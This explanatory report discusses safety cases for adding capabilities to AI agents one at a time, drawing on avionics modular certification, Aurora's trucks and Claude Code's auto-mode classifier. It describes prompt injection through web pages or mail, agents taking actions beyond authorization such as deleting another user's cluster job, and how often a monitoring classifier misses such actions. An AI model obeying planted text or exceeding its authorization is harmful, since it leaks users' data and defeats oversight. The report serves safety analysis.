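# Per-capability safety arguments for extending what AI agents may do

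## What a safety argument for one added capability is

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, to reach a goal someone has given it. At each step the model either writes text or calls a tool, such as a web service, a command line or another agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper on guardrails for agents, explains that the tool's output is added to the text the model works from and so affects what it does next. Developers usually extend agents one capability at a time. For example, an agent that could only read files might get a web browser, then a mail account some months later, and eventually permission to act without anyone approving each action.

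Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence justify potentially dangerous systems by writing a document called a safety case, and AI companies and government institutes have begun to adopt the practice. A developer who extends what an agent may do one capability at a time could in principle write a small safety case for each addition.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be convincing and understandable, and must show that a system is safe for one stated use in one stated environment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* uses the same definition for AI. Stating the use is essential. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim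 Trees*, a guide to drawing such arguments as diagrams, "System X is acceptably safe" is a weaker goal than "System X is acceptably safe to operate in this way". The developer bears the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence.

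Take an office assistant that a company gives to one of its employees. At first it may only read that employee's private files and answer questions about them. Later the company lets it open web pages, then send messages, then act unattended, for example overnight. A small safety case for the first stage might look like this:

- Claim: while the assistant works for this employee, nobody else learns the contents of the files through it.
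  - Argument: the contents can reach another person only if the assistant shows its answers to someone else or passes them on. It is therefore enough to rule out both.
    - Sub-claim: the assistant shows its answers only to the employee who has logged in.
      - Evidence: the results of tests on the login system.
    - Sub-claim: the assistant has no function that passes information on.
      - Evidence: the full list of its tools, which contains only file reading, and a network log from trial runs.

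The Ministry of Defence guide ranks arguments by merit. Formal proof and repeatable measurement come first, then statistics, then independent review, and last the quality of the process and the staff. The tool list above belongs near the top because anyone can check it. A claim about what the model will choose to write would have to rely on statistics from trials, which are weaker support, and most of the interesting claims about agents are of this kind. The guide also warns that a reviewer can check what is in the tree more easily than notice what its author left out. For example, the tree above has no branch for an employee who acts on a wrong summary.

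### What an agent can do and what it may do

Much of the literature, including *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, uses "capability" for how well an agent scores on benchmarks. Because this report is about permission, it calls that property "ability". Ability is what the underlying model could do, whether or not anyone lets it. A capability is a function that the agent has the equipment and permission to perform. The model inside the office assistant could write a good e-mail on the day the company installed it, but the assistant gained the capability to send e-mail only when the company connected a mail account and allowed its use.

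Companies already deliberately give some agents less autonomy than they are capable of. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates two systems at ExxonMobil on a five-level scale, once for ability and once for permitted autonomy. The first system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job from a single instruction (level four), but the company runs it at level three, where a person approves consequential steps and can reverse them, because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. The second answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It could carry out tasks (level three) but may only advise (level two), because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well can't be undone.

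The scheme lets the company raise or lower the permission without rating the ability again, which makes it easier to extend an agent in steps. The first example complicates this, because each specialised agent inside the data system rated level three on its own, but the combination rated level four. Zheng and colleagues conclude that assessors should rate the composed system rather than its separate components.

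### Kinds of extension

An extension is one step that adds a capability or lifts a restriction on an existing one. It can add a tool, remove a human approval, or widen an existing tool's access. For example, the office assistant could read one employee's files and may now read the department's shared drive.

The tools an agent has and how often it must ask for approval can vary independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which can run all day in the background without supervision. An agent with a dozen powerful tools, on the other hand, may stop to ask its user about everything. Giving the first agent a browser extends what it may do, and so does letting the second act without asking, even though that adds no tool.

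Anthropic is already removing approvals from a commercial product, its coding agent Claude Code. The agent originally asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users tired of this and stopped looking closely at what they approved, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a second model instead reviews each action before it runs and blocks those that exceed the task or seem to come from hostile content (Willison (2026), *Auto mode for Claude Code*, citing the documentation). Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026 (Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes unattended jobs, including one that compiles daily notes from code repositories, chat channels and a task tracker, which is close to the last stage of the office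 assistant.

### The operating domain

A safety case holds only under stated conditions, called the operating domain. The term comes from driverless cars, where the "operational design domain" is the roads, weather, hours and traffic for which engineers have designed a driving function. Under Hawkins's guidance for car makers, *Defining the operating environment*, the developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely inside the domain, that it detects when the conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver.

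*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) applies the idea to general-purpose AI. It argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general model without a defined domain, because the model has too many possible uses. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. The domain covers what people allow as well as what is physically feasible. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that can steer through a crowded corridor but is not allowed to do so at certain hours. If it enters during those hours, every guarantee that depended on the domain no longer holds, however well the robot steers.

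For an office assistant, the domain includes whose account it uses, whom it may write to and whether a person is watching. Some of these boundaries are easy to enforce. A few lines of ordinary software can block messages to addresses outside the company. It is much harder to detect that the employee has stopped reading messages before approving them, and Hawkins's second condition requires something similar.

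### The argument for "may send messages"

The argument next needs a list of hazards, which are states of the system that may lead to harm. Defence Standard 00-56 defines harm as death, injury, or damage to health, property or the environment, and a leaked diagnosis does not clearly fit any of these. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a method better suited to office work. They list the people an agent affects, ask what each person values, turn each value into a possible loss, and look for behaviour that could cause that loss.

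Their example is a calendar agent with tools to list events, change events and send e-mail. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's e-mail to the colleagues reveals the appointment. There is no attacker, and no tool malfunctions. The researchers derive a requirement from this loss of privacy that a notification must contain only the essential details of the event and leave out private reasons unless the user explicitly authorises including them.

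Other hazards involve an attacker. In prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, e-mail or PDF to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. An agent that can only talk would then give a bad answer, but one with delegated authority may send an e-mail or make a payment, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out.

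With these pieces in hand, the company can write out its argument for the third stage of the office assistant, which already reads files and opens web pages:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the send function added and everything else as it stands, the risk that the assistant discloses private information or sends a message the employee did not want is acceptably low. |
| Operating domain | One employee's account. Recipients inside the company only. Plain text, no attachments. The employee is present and approves each message. For any other recipient the function refuses and leaves a draft. |
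| Hazards | (a) A message tells its recipient something private. (b) A message goes to the wrong person. (c) Planted text causes the assistant to send a message. (d) A message commits the employee to something. |
| Test scenarios | (a) Move a meeting that clashes with a medical appointment. (b) Write to one of two colleagues who share a surname. (c) Summarise a web page that contains a hidden request to mail out a file. (d) Reply to a colleague who wants a firm delivery date. |
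| Assumptions about the rest | File reading: the assistant opens only files that this employee may open. Web: opening a page cannot itself carry file contents out of the company. Approval: the employee reads each message before approving it. Model: the version in use is the version that the company tested. |

The test results are the evidence. "Acceptably low" still needs a figure, or at least a standard that a reviewer could apply. The sample case in Buhl and colleagues, which concerns catastrophes, requires the yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths to be below one in ten million. A company would also have to set a limit for misdirected e-mail, though a very different one.

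Most of the difficulty is in the last row. Call the existing system S and the new function f. The tests support a conditional statement: if S is as described, then S with f added is acceptably safe. To conclude that the extended system is acceptably safe, someone must also show that S is as described, and S includes every function the company granted earlier. Suppose the company now gives the assistant access to the department's shared drive. The send function is unchanged, but hazard (a) can happen in many more ways, because there is more private material to leak and it is private to more people. If the company lets the assistant act unattended, the assumption about approval becomes false, and the assistant leaves the operating domain covered by the argument for sending messages.

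Writing such dependencies down as assumptions is normal practice. The Ministry of Defence guide recommends it for systems made of several parts, each with its own safety case. The case for system A, for example, might argue that A is safe provided system B is in a certain configuration. The Ministry's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) notes that the claim is then only as strong as the assumptions are realistic. It also tells project teams to reconcile the cases for sub-systems with the case for the whole system, and to revise a safety case when the system takes on new activities. Similarly, Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state how independently an agent may act. A new tool or a new setting can invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply again.

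Two of the four assumptions in the table look doubtful. Anthropic's experience with approval fatigue suggests that employees will not go on reading every message, so the company would need its own evidence that they will. The other doubtful assumption concerns the model, which the company probably rents from an AI developer. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a similar decision for a fictional robotics firm that wants to use a coding agent. They found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model that they could build into their own, and that the leading developers do not currently supply one. Lee and colleagues add that the model's owner may update it without notice, which would leave the company using a different version from the one it tested.

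### One function at a time, or the whole

It is unclear whether developers can govern the growth of an agent by giving each added capability its own safety argument and evidence, since every such argument depends on the rest of the system. Some engineers would argue for each function separately and manage these dependencies explicitly, by dividing the safety case into modules and recording in contracts what each module relies on. Others would compare each extension with the practice it replaces, such as an employee clicking "approve" without reading, and accept the extension if it is at least as safe. Still others hold that a decision can only be supported by an argument that covers the model, its tools, its users and its setting together. This approach is closer to the risk reports that AI companies write about whole models.

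## The case for arguing one function at a time

Military aircraft engineers worked out how to argue for the safety of one function at a time in order to reduce costs. An aircraft may stay in service for decades, during which its owner replaces computers, fixes faults and adds functions. After each change, someone has to show again that the aircraft is safe, which is called re-certification. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* that for many changes, re-certification cost nearly as much as the first certification, or more.

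They wrote on behalf of the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies that included BAE Systems and General Dynamics. The member companies had found that, for all but the most trivial changes, the cost of re-certification depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. They wanted it to depend on the size and complexity of the change, so that an owner could certify each improvement when it was ready instead of saving up several to certify together.

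The method comes from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) is about integrated modular avionics, in which many programs share a set of computers and engineers can add programs or move them between computers. A conventional safety case covers only one fixed arrangement. Engineers could argue that every possible arrangement is safe, which is far too much work for all but the smallest systems, or they could argue that one is safe and start again after each change.

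Large parts of a conventional safety case often do not need to be reviewed again after a change. But Kelly explains that nobody can justify skipping them, because the document does not show how far the effects of the change might reach. The modular method is meant to provide that justification.

### Modules and contracts

Engineers start by listing the changes they expect over the system's life. The Working Group's list included new requests from the Ministry of Defence, aircrew and regulators, as well as repairs and the replacement of obsolete hardware. The number of possible changes is huge, so Fenn and colleagues narrowed the list by considering each change's likelihood, size, frequency and relevance to safety.

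They then divide the safety case into modules, each with its own claims, argument and evidence. They use the list of changes to decide where the boundaries go, separating arguments that will probably need rewriting from those that should last. Ideally, the modules follow the system's own divisions, so that each program has one module.

Next they record each module's guarantees, which are the properties its argument supports, and its dependencies, which are the properties that must hold elsewhere for those guarantees to be valid. Kelly also requires each module to publish its evidence and all the conditions it assumes, including those buried deep in the argument. As an example of the damage hidden assumptions can do, he cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its first flight in 1996 while running software reused from its predecessor.

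The wording of these entries affects how long they last. Kelly advises engineers to state the result they need and leave out the mechanism. If a program's argument requires only that "memory is partitioned", a supplier can change the way the computer partitions memory without affecting that argument. He also warns against assuming narrower conditions than necessary. A module that holds between 10 and 20°C is incompatible with one that holds between 20 and 30°C, even if both arguments are sound.

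Finally, engineers join the modules with contracts. A contract records which guarantee in one module satisfies which dependency in another, and which conditions the two modules share. The dependent module refers only to the contract, so when the module providing the guarantee changes, engineers update the contract and leave the dependent module as it was.

Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues give an example from aircraft software in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*. The module for the applications relies on the computing platform to prevent unwanted communication between them. The module for the platform guarantees that the platform keeps programs in separate partitions. The contract matches this guarantee to the applications' requirement and explains why partitioning is enough. In this simplified example, the platform's evidence covers only two partitions, p and q, so the contract must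 be limited to them and would not cover an application later placed in a third.

### One chain worked through

Fenn and colleagues illustrate how such links build up with two software elements, A and B:

- Element A: if dependency D1 holds, guarantee G1 holds.
- Element B: if dependencies D2 and D3 both hold, guarantee G2 holds.
- Contract: G1 satisfies D2.

So G2 holds if D1 and D3 hold. Those two still need support, either from the guarantees of other elements or from evidence of their own, and so on until every dependency is supported.

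The office assistant from the previous section can serve as an example. A is a mail gateway, ordinary software that refuses any message to an address outside the company. G1 is "every message the assistant sends goes to a company address", and D1 is "the assistant can send messages only through the gateway". B is the send function. G2 is "no outsider receives a message from the assistant". It depends on D2, "messages go only to company addresses", and on D3, "no company address forwards its mail to an outsider".

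Suppose the company buys a gateway from a different vendor, and the new gateway offers G1 under the same condition, D1. The company has to write a new argument for the gateway and check it against the contract, but the argument for the send function remains valid.

Suppose the company now lets the assistant fill in forms on web pages. Some web forms send e-mail, so D1 is no longer true. An engineer who looks up D1 finds that G1 depends on it, that the contract passes G1 on to the send function, and that G2 therefore no longer has support. The company might restore D1 by blocking form submissions to mail services, or give up G2 and argue for something weaker. Without the record, the company could easily have tested the browser, found that it filled in forms correctly, and never looked again at the argument for e-mail.

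### The argument for independence

A chain like this covers only the dependencies that someone has written down. Programs that share a computer can also disturb each other in unintended ways. One may overwrite another's memory, or run so long that another gets no processor time. If engineers argue that a system is safe because functions A, B and C are each safe, they are assuming that the functions are independent, and Kelly gives that assumption its own module.

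Ideally, engineers make this non-interference argument once, based on the platform. A hardware memory management unit stops one program from writing to another's memory, and a scheduler enforces time limits. The argument then holds whichever programs the owner installs.

Intended interactions are harder, because they depend on which programs are present. Kelly separates two ways they can fail. One program may send another the wrong number, or the data bus may corrupt the right one. Engineers can argue once for the integrity of the bus, but they need a new argument about what each set of programs sends.

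This division of labour determines what a change costs. For a generic avionics system with two applications and 14 modules, Kelly works out how far some typical changes would spread, provided the revised modules keep their promises to the others:

| Change | Modules to write or revise | Modules that stand |
|---|---|---|
| Modify application A | The argument for A | The other 13 |
| Add application C | A new argument for C, the argument for this particular configuration, and the argument about interactions | The other 12 |
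| Introduce a new type of hardware | The hardware argument, and others that deal with specific hardware | All the rest |

Some changes affect much more of the safety argument. Kelly considers a new way of managing memory that creates new ways for applications to affect one another unintentionally. Engineers would have to revise the argument about interactions, probably the argument for each application, and perhaps the top-level claim. So small changes require little rework only as long as the platform underneath them stays the same.

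A system can be dangerous even when every part of it is safe. Kelly agrees that nobody should expect the arguments for the parts to add up to a complete argument. But he calls it a misconception that a modular case cannot deal with the behaviour of the whole, since engineers can write further modules about combinations and interactions. The generic argument by C. H. Pygott that Kelly reworked includes an example. If a program that supplies data to the engine manager closes early during shutdown, the engine might run up uncontrollably, even though each program did what its own specification required. A modular case can cover this hazard, but only if someone identifies it.

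### The trial on a mission computer

The Ministry of Defence paid the Working Group to try the method on a real project. The Group built a modular safety case for the software of a mission computer on an aircraft the Ministry was buying from BAE Systems. A conventional safety case went ahead alongside it, so the aircraft did not depend on the experiment. Fenn and colleagues describe the modular version as a full-scale alternative that could replace the conventional one when the techniques were mature enough.

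The trial covered only software and left the rest of the aircraft to later work. It also covered only modular certification, which means building the case in modules. The Group said the process for incremental certification, which means re-certifying a change by re-examining only the affected modules, was "still immature".

Fenn and colleagues conclude that the modular approach is feasible for this type of computer. The result is meaningful because the case was full-size and concerned an actual aircraft. But the trial did not make a change to the finished case and compare the costs, so the saving that motivated the work remained, in the Group's word, an "assertion".

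The engineers took the guarantees and dependencies from existing design documents by hand, which they judged adequate for the level of assurance they needed. Higher-risk systems would need a more formal way to find dependencies. Fenn and colleagues found it hard to fit the reasons behind a contract into the tables that Kelly had proposed, so they drew contracts as small arguments. Matching the assumed conditions of two modules was "extremely problematic", because people who develop modules independently describe their conditions in different terms. The platform's argument might refer to operating system modes unknown to the people who wrote the application's argument. The engineers settled for a weaker test, in which the guarantee must satisfy the need under the conditions of the module that needs it, and all the conditions must be able to hold at once. They left compatibility between contexts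 as an open problem.

More than a decade later, some of the same engineers still argued in *Making Modular Assurance Cases Work Using Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (Fenn, Wei and colleagues, 2020) that modular cases could bring extensive benefits, but they acknowledged that uptake by industry "has been slow". They hoped that a common data standard for safety cases would help with some of the obstacles. Kelly had noted in 2001 that success also depends on the certifying authority accepting that an unbroken contract makes re-examination unnecessary. If the authority still asks to see the whole case again, the owner saves no money after paying for the modules.

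### Aurora's trucks

Aurora Innovation, an American company that operates driverless trucks, has publicly widened the trucks' operating domain in a series of extensions. These differ from a developer adding tools to an agent, because they don't add functions to the trucks.

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a general framework of claims, from which the company makes a separate safety case for each use and domain. While a human operator sits at the wheel, the case includes claims about the operator's training and ability to take control. When there is no operator, other claims replace these. Each new case builds on those the company has already completed.

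The service between Dallas and Houston began on 1 May 2025. Before removing the operators, Aurora completed its safety case for the route and shared it with two federal agencies and several in Texas, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*. The trucks could drive in sustained winds of up to 25 miles per hour. Aurora also uses software to block routes outside the domain, and keeps its trucks off icy roads because it has not designed them for ice.

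The domain then grew with successive software releases. Trucking Dive, a trade publication, reported that driverless night runs began in July 2025. Aurora's *The road never sleeps* (2025) reports that the company's trucks had already hauled more than 3,000 loads at night with operators on board, covering over 700,000 miles. Its engineers had also recreated past collisions on the route in simulation and varied the details. A further release added the route from Fort Worth to El Paso, for which Aurora had to validate its trucks against fast-moving dust storms, a lesser hazard on the old route.

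Rain took longer to validate. Aurora had planned to add bad weather during 2025, but validation was delayed until a release in January 2026. In February, Aurora (2026) announced that the trucks could drive themselves in rain, fog and heavy wind, and that weather had constrained driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in the previous year. The company was evidently willing to lose a good deal of business while it waited for evidence, as any developer who extends a system in steps must be.

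Most of this evidence comes from Aurora itself. The company also reports 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 with no collisions that it attributes to its system, but that distance is too short to show much about fatal crashes. Some outside evidence exists, but it is more limited.

Less than three weeks after the launch, the truck manufacturer PACCAR asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the base vehicle contained certain prototype parts, Trucking Dive reported. Aurora moved its observer from the back of the cab to the front. In *Updating our driverless operations*, Aurora maintained that this was unnecessary for safety, citing nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, and wrote that the observer would not operate the vehicle. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person would be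 able to intervene if needed.

In the Working Group's terms, this looks like a dependency without a matching guarantee. The argument for the driving system relies on the truck, and the truck's manufacturer was not ready to vouch for it without a driver. Millions of tests of the driving system do not show whether the truck itself is fit to run that way. As a result, at least some of the miles that Aurora counts as driverless had a person in the driver's seat. Aurora planned to end this arrangement with new hardware on a different make of truck.

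The second piece is an audit. In June 2026 Edge Case, a safety engineering company, announced that it had spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case. It examined the structure of the entire case and a sample of claims that it chose. It found the case well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained. The finding on maintenance matters most here, because Aurora was extending its routes and validating new capabilities when it commissioned the review. However, Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case states that he has no part in selecting projects or influencing reports. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that it had already commissioned a similar audit from the testing company TÜV SÜD (Waymo, 2025).

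Extensions have continued since. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported the launch of the new trucks in July. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reported that in August Aurora and a competitor, Kodiak, received the first permits to test autonomous trucks in California, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the state's rules repealed.

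Aurora's experience supports deciding on each extension separately, with its own evidence, but it is weaker support for modular certification. Each step came with new software for the whole driving system, and the company ran more than four million tests before it cleared the release that added rain. Aurora gives only a total for the release, so it is unclear how many tests concerned rain and how many repeated earlier work. If most were repeats, the amount of testing still depended on the size of the system. That may be practical when the tests run in simulation, and it may well be safer, but it does not avoid the repeated work that the avionics engineers wanted to eliminate.

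### The same questions for an agent

Fenn and colleagues list four questions for deciding whether a design suits their method. Can engineers feasibly construct stand-alone arguments about the elements? Can they isolate the interactions between the elements and argue about those? Can they argue that the elements do not interfere? And can they do all this to the required level of assurance?

The mission computer did well enough on these questions for the Group to recommend the method for systems like it. AI agents do much worse, mainly because one model makes the decisions for every function. The model also works from a single context, the running text that contains its instructions, the conversation and the output of its tools.

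Stand-alone arguments are hard to make for functions that share a model. Part of the office assistant's send function is ordinary code that hands a message to the mail server, and that code can have its own module. But the model decides what to write and to whom, and it also decides which files to read and which pages to open. The company could put the model in a module and let every other argument depend on it. That module would have to guarantee something like "the model acts only on the employee's instructions", whatever text the functions might bring in. At present, developers can support such a claim only with statistics from trials, which are much weaker than the guarantee a memory management unit provides.

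A new version of the model would also affect every argument at once, as the new memory management did in Kelly's example. The Working Group expected each supplier to deliver a module for its own component, or at least evidence for one, but Barrett and colleagues found that the leading AI developers do not yet supply such a module for their models.

Isolating the interactions is no easier. Two avionics programs exchange data over declared connections, but in an agent anything in the context can influence any later action, so a web page may affect an e-mail even though nobody designed a connection between them. This fits a category Kelly takes from a European railway standard, unintended interactions through intended connections. His example is a faulty processor that floods a shared data bus and disrupts another processor. Prompt injection is similar. The planted text reaches the model by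 the route meant to carry web pages, and the company can't close that route without giving up the ability to read them.

This also affects how much work an extension takes. According to Kelly's table, adding an application reopens the argument about interactions. In a well-partitioned aircraft, engineers only need to consider the few programs that exchange data with the new one. If an agent's ten functions share one context, an eleventh could interact with any of them, and there are also combinations of three or more to consider. The work then grows with the size of the system, which is the problem the avionics engineers set out to solve.

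To ensure non-interference, an aircraft computer treats any write by one program to another's memory as a fault. But an agent's functions share memory by design, because the agent has to remember what it read in a file in order to write an email about it.

The level of assurance is therefore lower. The Working Group could find dependencies by reading design documents, but no comparable document lists which parts of a model's input affect which of its actions. Engineers would have to find these dependencies by experiment and could never be sure they had found them all.

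### Isolation outside the model

Defenders of the modular method can reasonably reply that developers of agents can treat the model as a component that may do anything, and place the guarantees in the software around it. Similarly, the platform in an aircraft's computer keeps programs apart even if one of them is faulty, so safety does not depend on each program avoiding interference with the others.

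The mail gateway is one such guarantee. It blocks mail to an outside address whether the model chose the address by mistake or because of planted text. Similarly, the company can give the assistant credentials that open only one folder. It can also divide the agent so that one copy of the model reads web pages in a separate context, with no access to files or mail, and returns only a date or a price in a fixed format. A hostile page could then cause a wrong price, but it could not pass on an instruction to mail out a file. Rules about which tools a single agent may hold at once follow the same idea.

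Engineers can test these barriers as ordinary software, and the barriers stay in place when the model changes. The argument for a gateway can therefore be a module with a guarantee and a short list of dependencies. Aurora similarly uses software to block routes outside the domain. It also encodes some traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, as fixed constraints on a planner that otherwise learns from human drivers.

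Barriers of this kind control where information can go, but they are much less useful for judging whether a permitted message has appropriate contents. The calendar agent that Doshi, Hong and colleagues describe wrote to the right colleagues about the right meeting, but revealed a medical appointment. A gateway that checks addresses would have let the message through. In Kelly's terms, the program sent the wrong value over a sound bus. The company could add a second model to check the contents of messages, as Anthropic does for the actions of its coding agent, but the evidence would again be statistical.

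Isolation also makes an agent less useful. Suppose the employee asks what an unusual clause in a contract means. If nothing from the files may reach the web, the assistant cannot search for the clause, because the query would send its text outside the company. Someone will eventually ask for an exception, which will need its own safety argument.

How much the method helps with an agent therefore depends on the extension. If the assistant gains access to one more folder, software can enforce the limits, and most of the argument can be about that software. If it gains the ability to send messages, the gateway can control who receives them, but an argument about the model has to cover their contents. Permission to act without approval is the hardest of the three, because it adds no new tool for the company to restrict. It also removes the employee's approval, which the argument for sending messages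 relied on. A good set of contracts would at least show the company every argument that this change invalidates.

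## The case for comparing each extension with what it replaces

When letting an agent act without approval is too hard to justify on its own, a developer can instead make a comparative argument that the agent is at least as safe without the approvals as it was with them.

Let R(old) be the expected annual harm under current practice, and R(new) the expected annual harm after the extension. An absolute argument has to show that R(new) is below some limit, while a comparative argument only has to show that R(new) is no greater than R(old). Using a comparative argument, the company with the office assistant would no longer need to decide how many misdirected e-mails a year are acceptable. It could also leave much of the existing system out of the argument. For example, if the assistant sometimes opens the wrong file and the extension does not affect how often, the resulting harm is in both R(old)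 and R(new) and cancels out.

There is also a practical reason to compare. While a developer gathers evidence for an absolute claim, people carry on with the old practice, which may be more dangerous than the extension.

Transport regulators already compare new systems with what they replace. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a similar criterion for driverless vehicles, called positive risk balance, which requires that they cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds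 that both the United Nations and the European Union use human driving as the baseline in their rules for automated vehicles, but criticises the UN rules for not tying the comparison to an operating domain. The domain matters because people drive much better on a dry motorway than on an icy lane, so the same vehicle could pass against one baseline and fail against the other.

### A classifier in place of the user

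Claude Code's auto mode is a large-scale example of an extension justified by comparison. Before it existed, users tired of approving commands had two alternatives. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage but which takes work to set up and maintain, or they could switch off the permission checks altogether. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an option between the two.

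Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews each action, assesses how much damage the action could do, for instance by destroying data or sending it outside the user's environment, and whether the user authorised it. In Anthropic's example, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the best-matching name on a shared cluster. The classifier should block this, because the job might belong to someone else. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking the user.

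Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions before the launch:

| Actions tested | Number | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the employee had authorised | 52 | Allowed the action | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowed the action | 5.7% |

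The second row matters most for safety but has the least data. Its 17% is nine of 52 actions, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

Anthropic wrote that whether 17% is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". Auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully reviewed every action. Anthropic said it was meant for the former, and for tasks where careful review was not worth the effort. It released auto mode as an optional preview and recommended using it in isolated environments.

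### The evidence for making it the default

To make auto mode the default in August, Anthropic needed a different comparison, because the change would also affect people who had been approving each action. It asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. It published attack tests by outside companies and two direct comparisons with human approval.

The first was an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous actually ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to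 fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring human approval as well as the classifier's would therefore have added almost nothing in this experiment, raising the share of commands stopped from 89% to just under 90%.

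The testers were not working in their own code or on real projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes are ambiguous. The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

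The second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade them. The model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level tested.

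This comparison involves real work and consequences, but it is not an experiment. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have differed from those who did not, and may have used it for different tasks. The accounts had also opted in to data sharing. A model's grades can be wrong, and Anthropic reports the percentages but not the number of sessions.

The most serious limit is that the comparison covers only flagged sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety systems flag one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, making auto mode more dangerous. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish how often it flags each kind of session.

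Even so, the experiment and the production data both favor auto mode, and the gap in the experiment is very large. Together they are good evidence that auto mode stops more dangerous actions than most users do when asked for approval.

### A weak baseline

Being at least as safe as current practice is only reassuring if current practice is reasonably safe. A program that blocked one command in five at random would catch more dangerous commands than these testers did, but nobody would call it safe.

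Anthropic attributes the poor result to approval fatigue. In the experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Users of Claude Code also approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure is weaker evidence by itself because most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

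Independent research also finds that people often approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often did this for at least one type of action. So did 61% of those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either, since the share was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among the rest. These figures are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

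People also approve for reasons other than inattention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that time pressure, trust in the agent and the importance of the task affect how closely people look. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

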